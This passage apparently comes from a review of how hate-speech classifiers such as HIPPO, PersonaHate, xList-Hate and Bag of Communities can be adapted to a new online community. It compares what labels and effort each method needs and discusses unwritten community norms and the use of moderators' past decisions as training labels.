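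HIPPO's prompts don't define "hateful", which is a weakness when adapting it to a new community. Edman and colleagues say the model lets moderators set more flexible guidelines, but they didn't test it with written guidelines.

### What the community has to supply

| Remedy | Labels from the new community | Main cost | How the community can state its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | enough for fine-tuning | processing unlabelled text | through labels |
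| Multi-task training, domain adaptation | usually some | labelling | through labels |
| Bag of Communities | none to start | collecting other sites' posts | through labels added later |
| Posts written to fool a model | new posts with labels | trained annotators | in guidelines for annotators |
| Compositional training | none for familiar rules | marking phrases, generating text | partly, by changing the final rules |
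| PersonaHate | none | generating and judging text | perhaps in the judges' definition |
| xList-Hate | some, to refit the tree | ten prompts per post | through labels or new questions |
| HIPPO | none | about a day of training | only by naming a category |

Bag of Communities has the most relevant test, because its first version was trained without examples from the site and was judged against the decisions of the site's own moderators. xList-Hate, the reduced versions of HIPPO, and DeBERTa trained on PersonaHate were also tested on datasets whose labels were not used in their training. But many of the test posts came from Twitter, which also supplied much of the training data for xList-Hate and HIPPO, and the labels followed definitions written by research teams. Most of the multi-task and domain-adaptation experiments used some data from the target in training.

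A prompted model or a checklist is the easiest starting point for a forum with a clear written policy, but communities don't write down everything they enforce. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues used 2.8 million Reddit comments to study norms, which they describe as arising from interaction and varying significantly between communities. A chess forum may let two regulars call each other "patzer" but object when one of them says it to a beginner. No language model can find that rule in a policy that consists only of "be civil".

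Moderators' past decisions reflect their forum's rules, so a forum that has kept its deleted posts already has some useful labels. It should check them before training on them, because a classifier trained on decisions from one of Gazzetta's stricter periods, for example, would stay strict after the moderators became more lenient.
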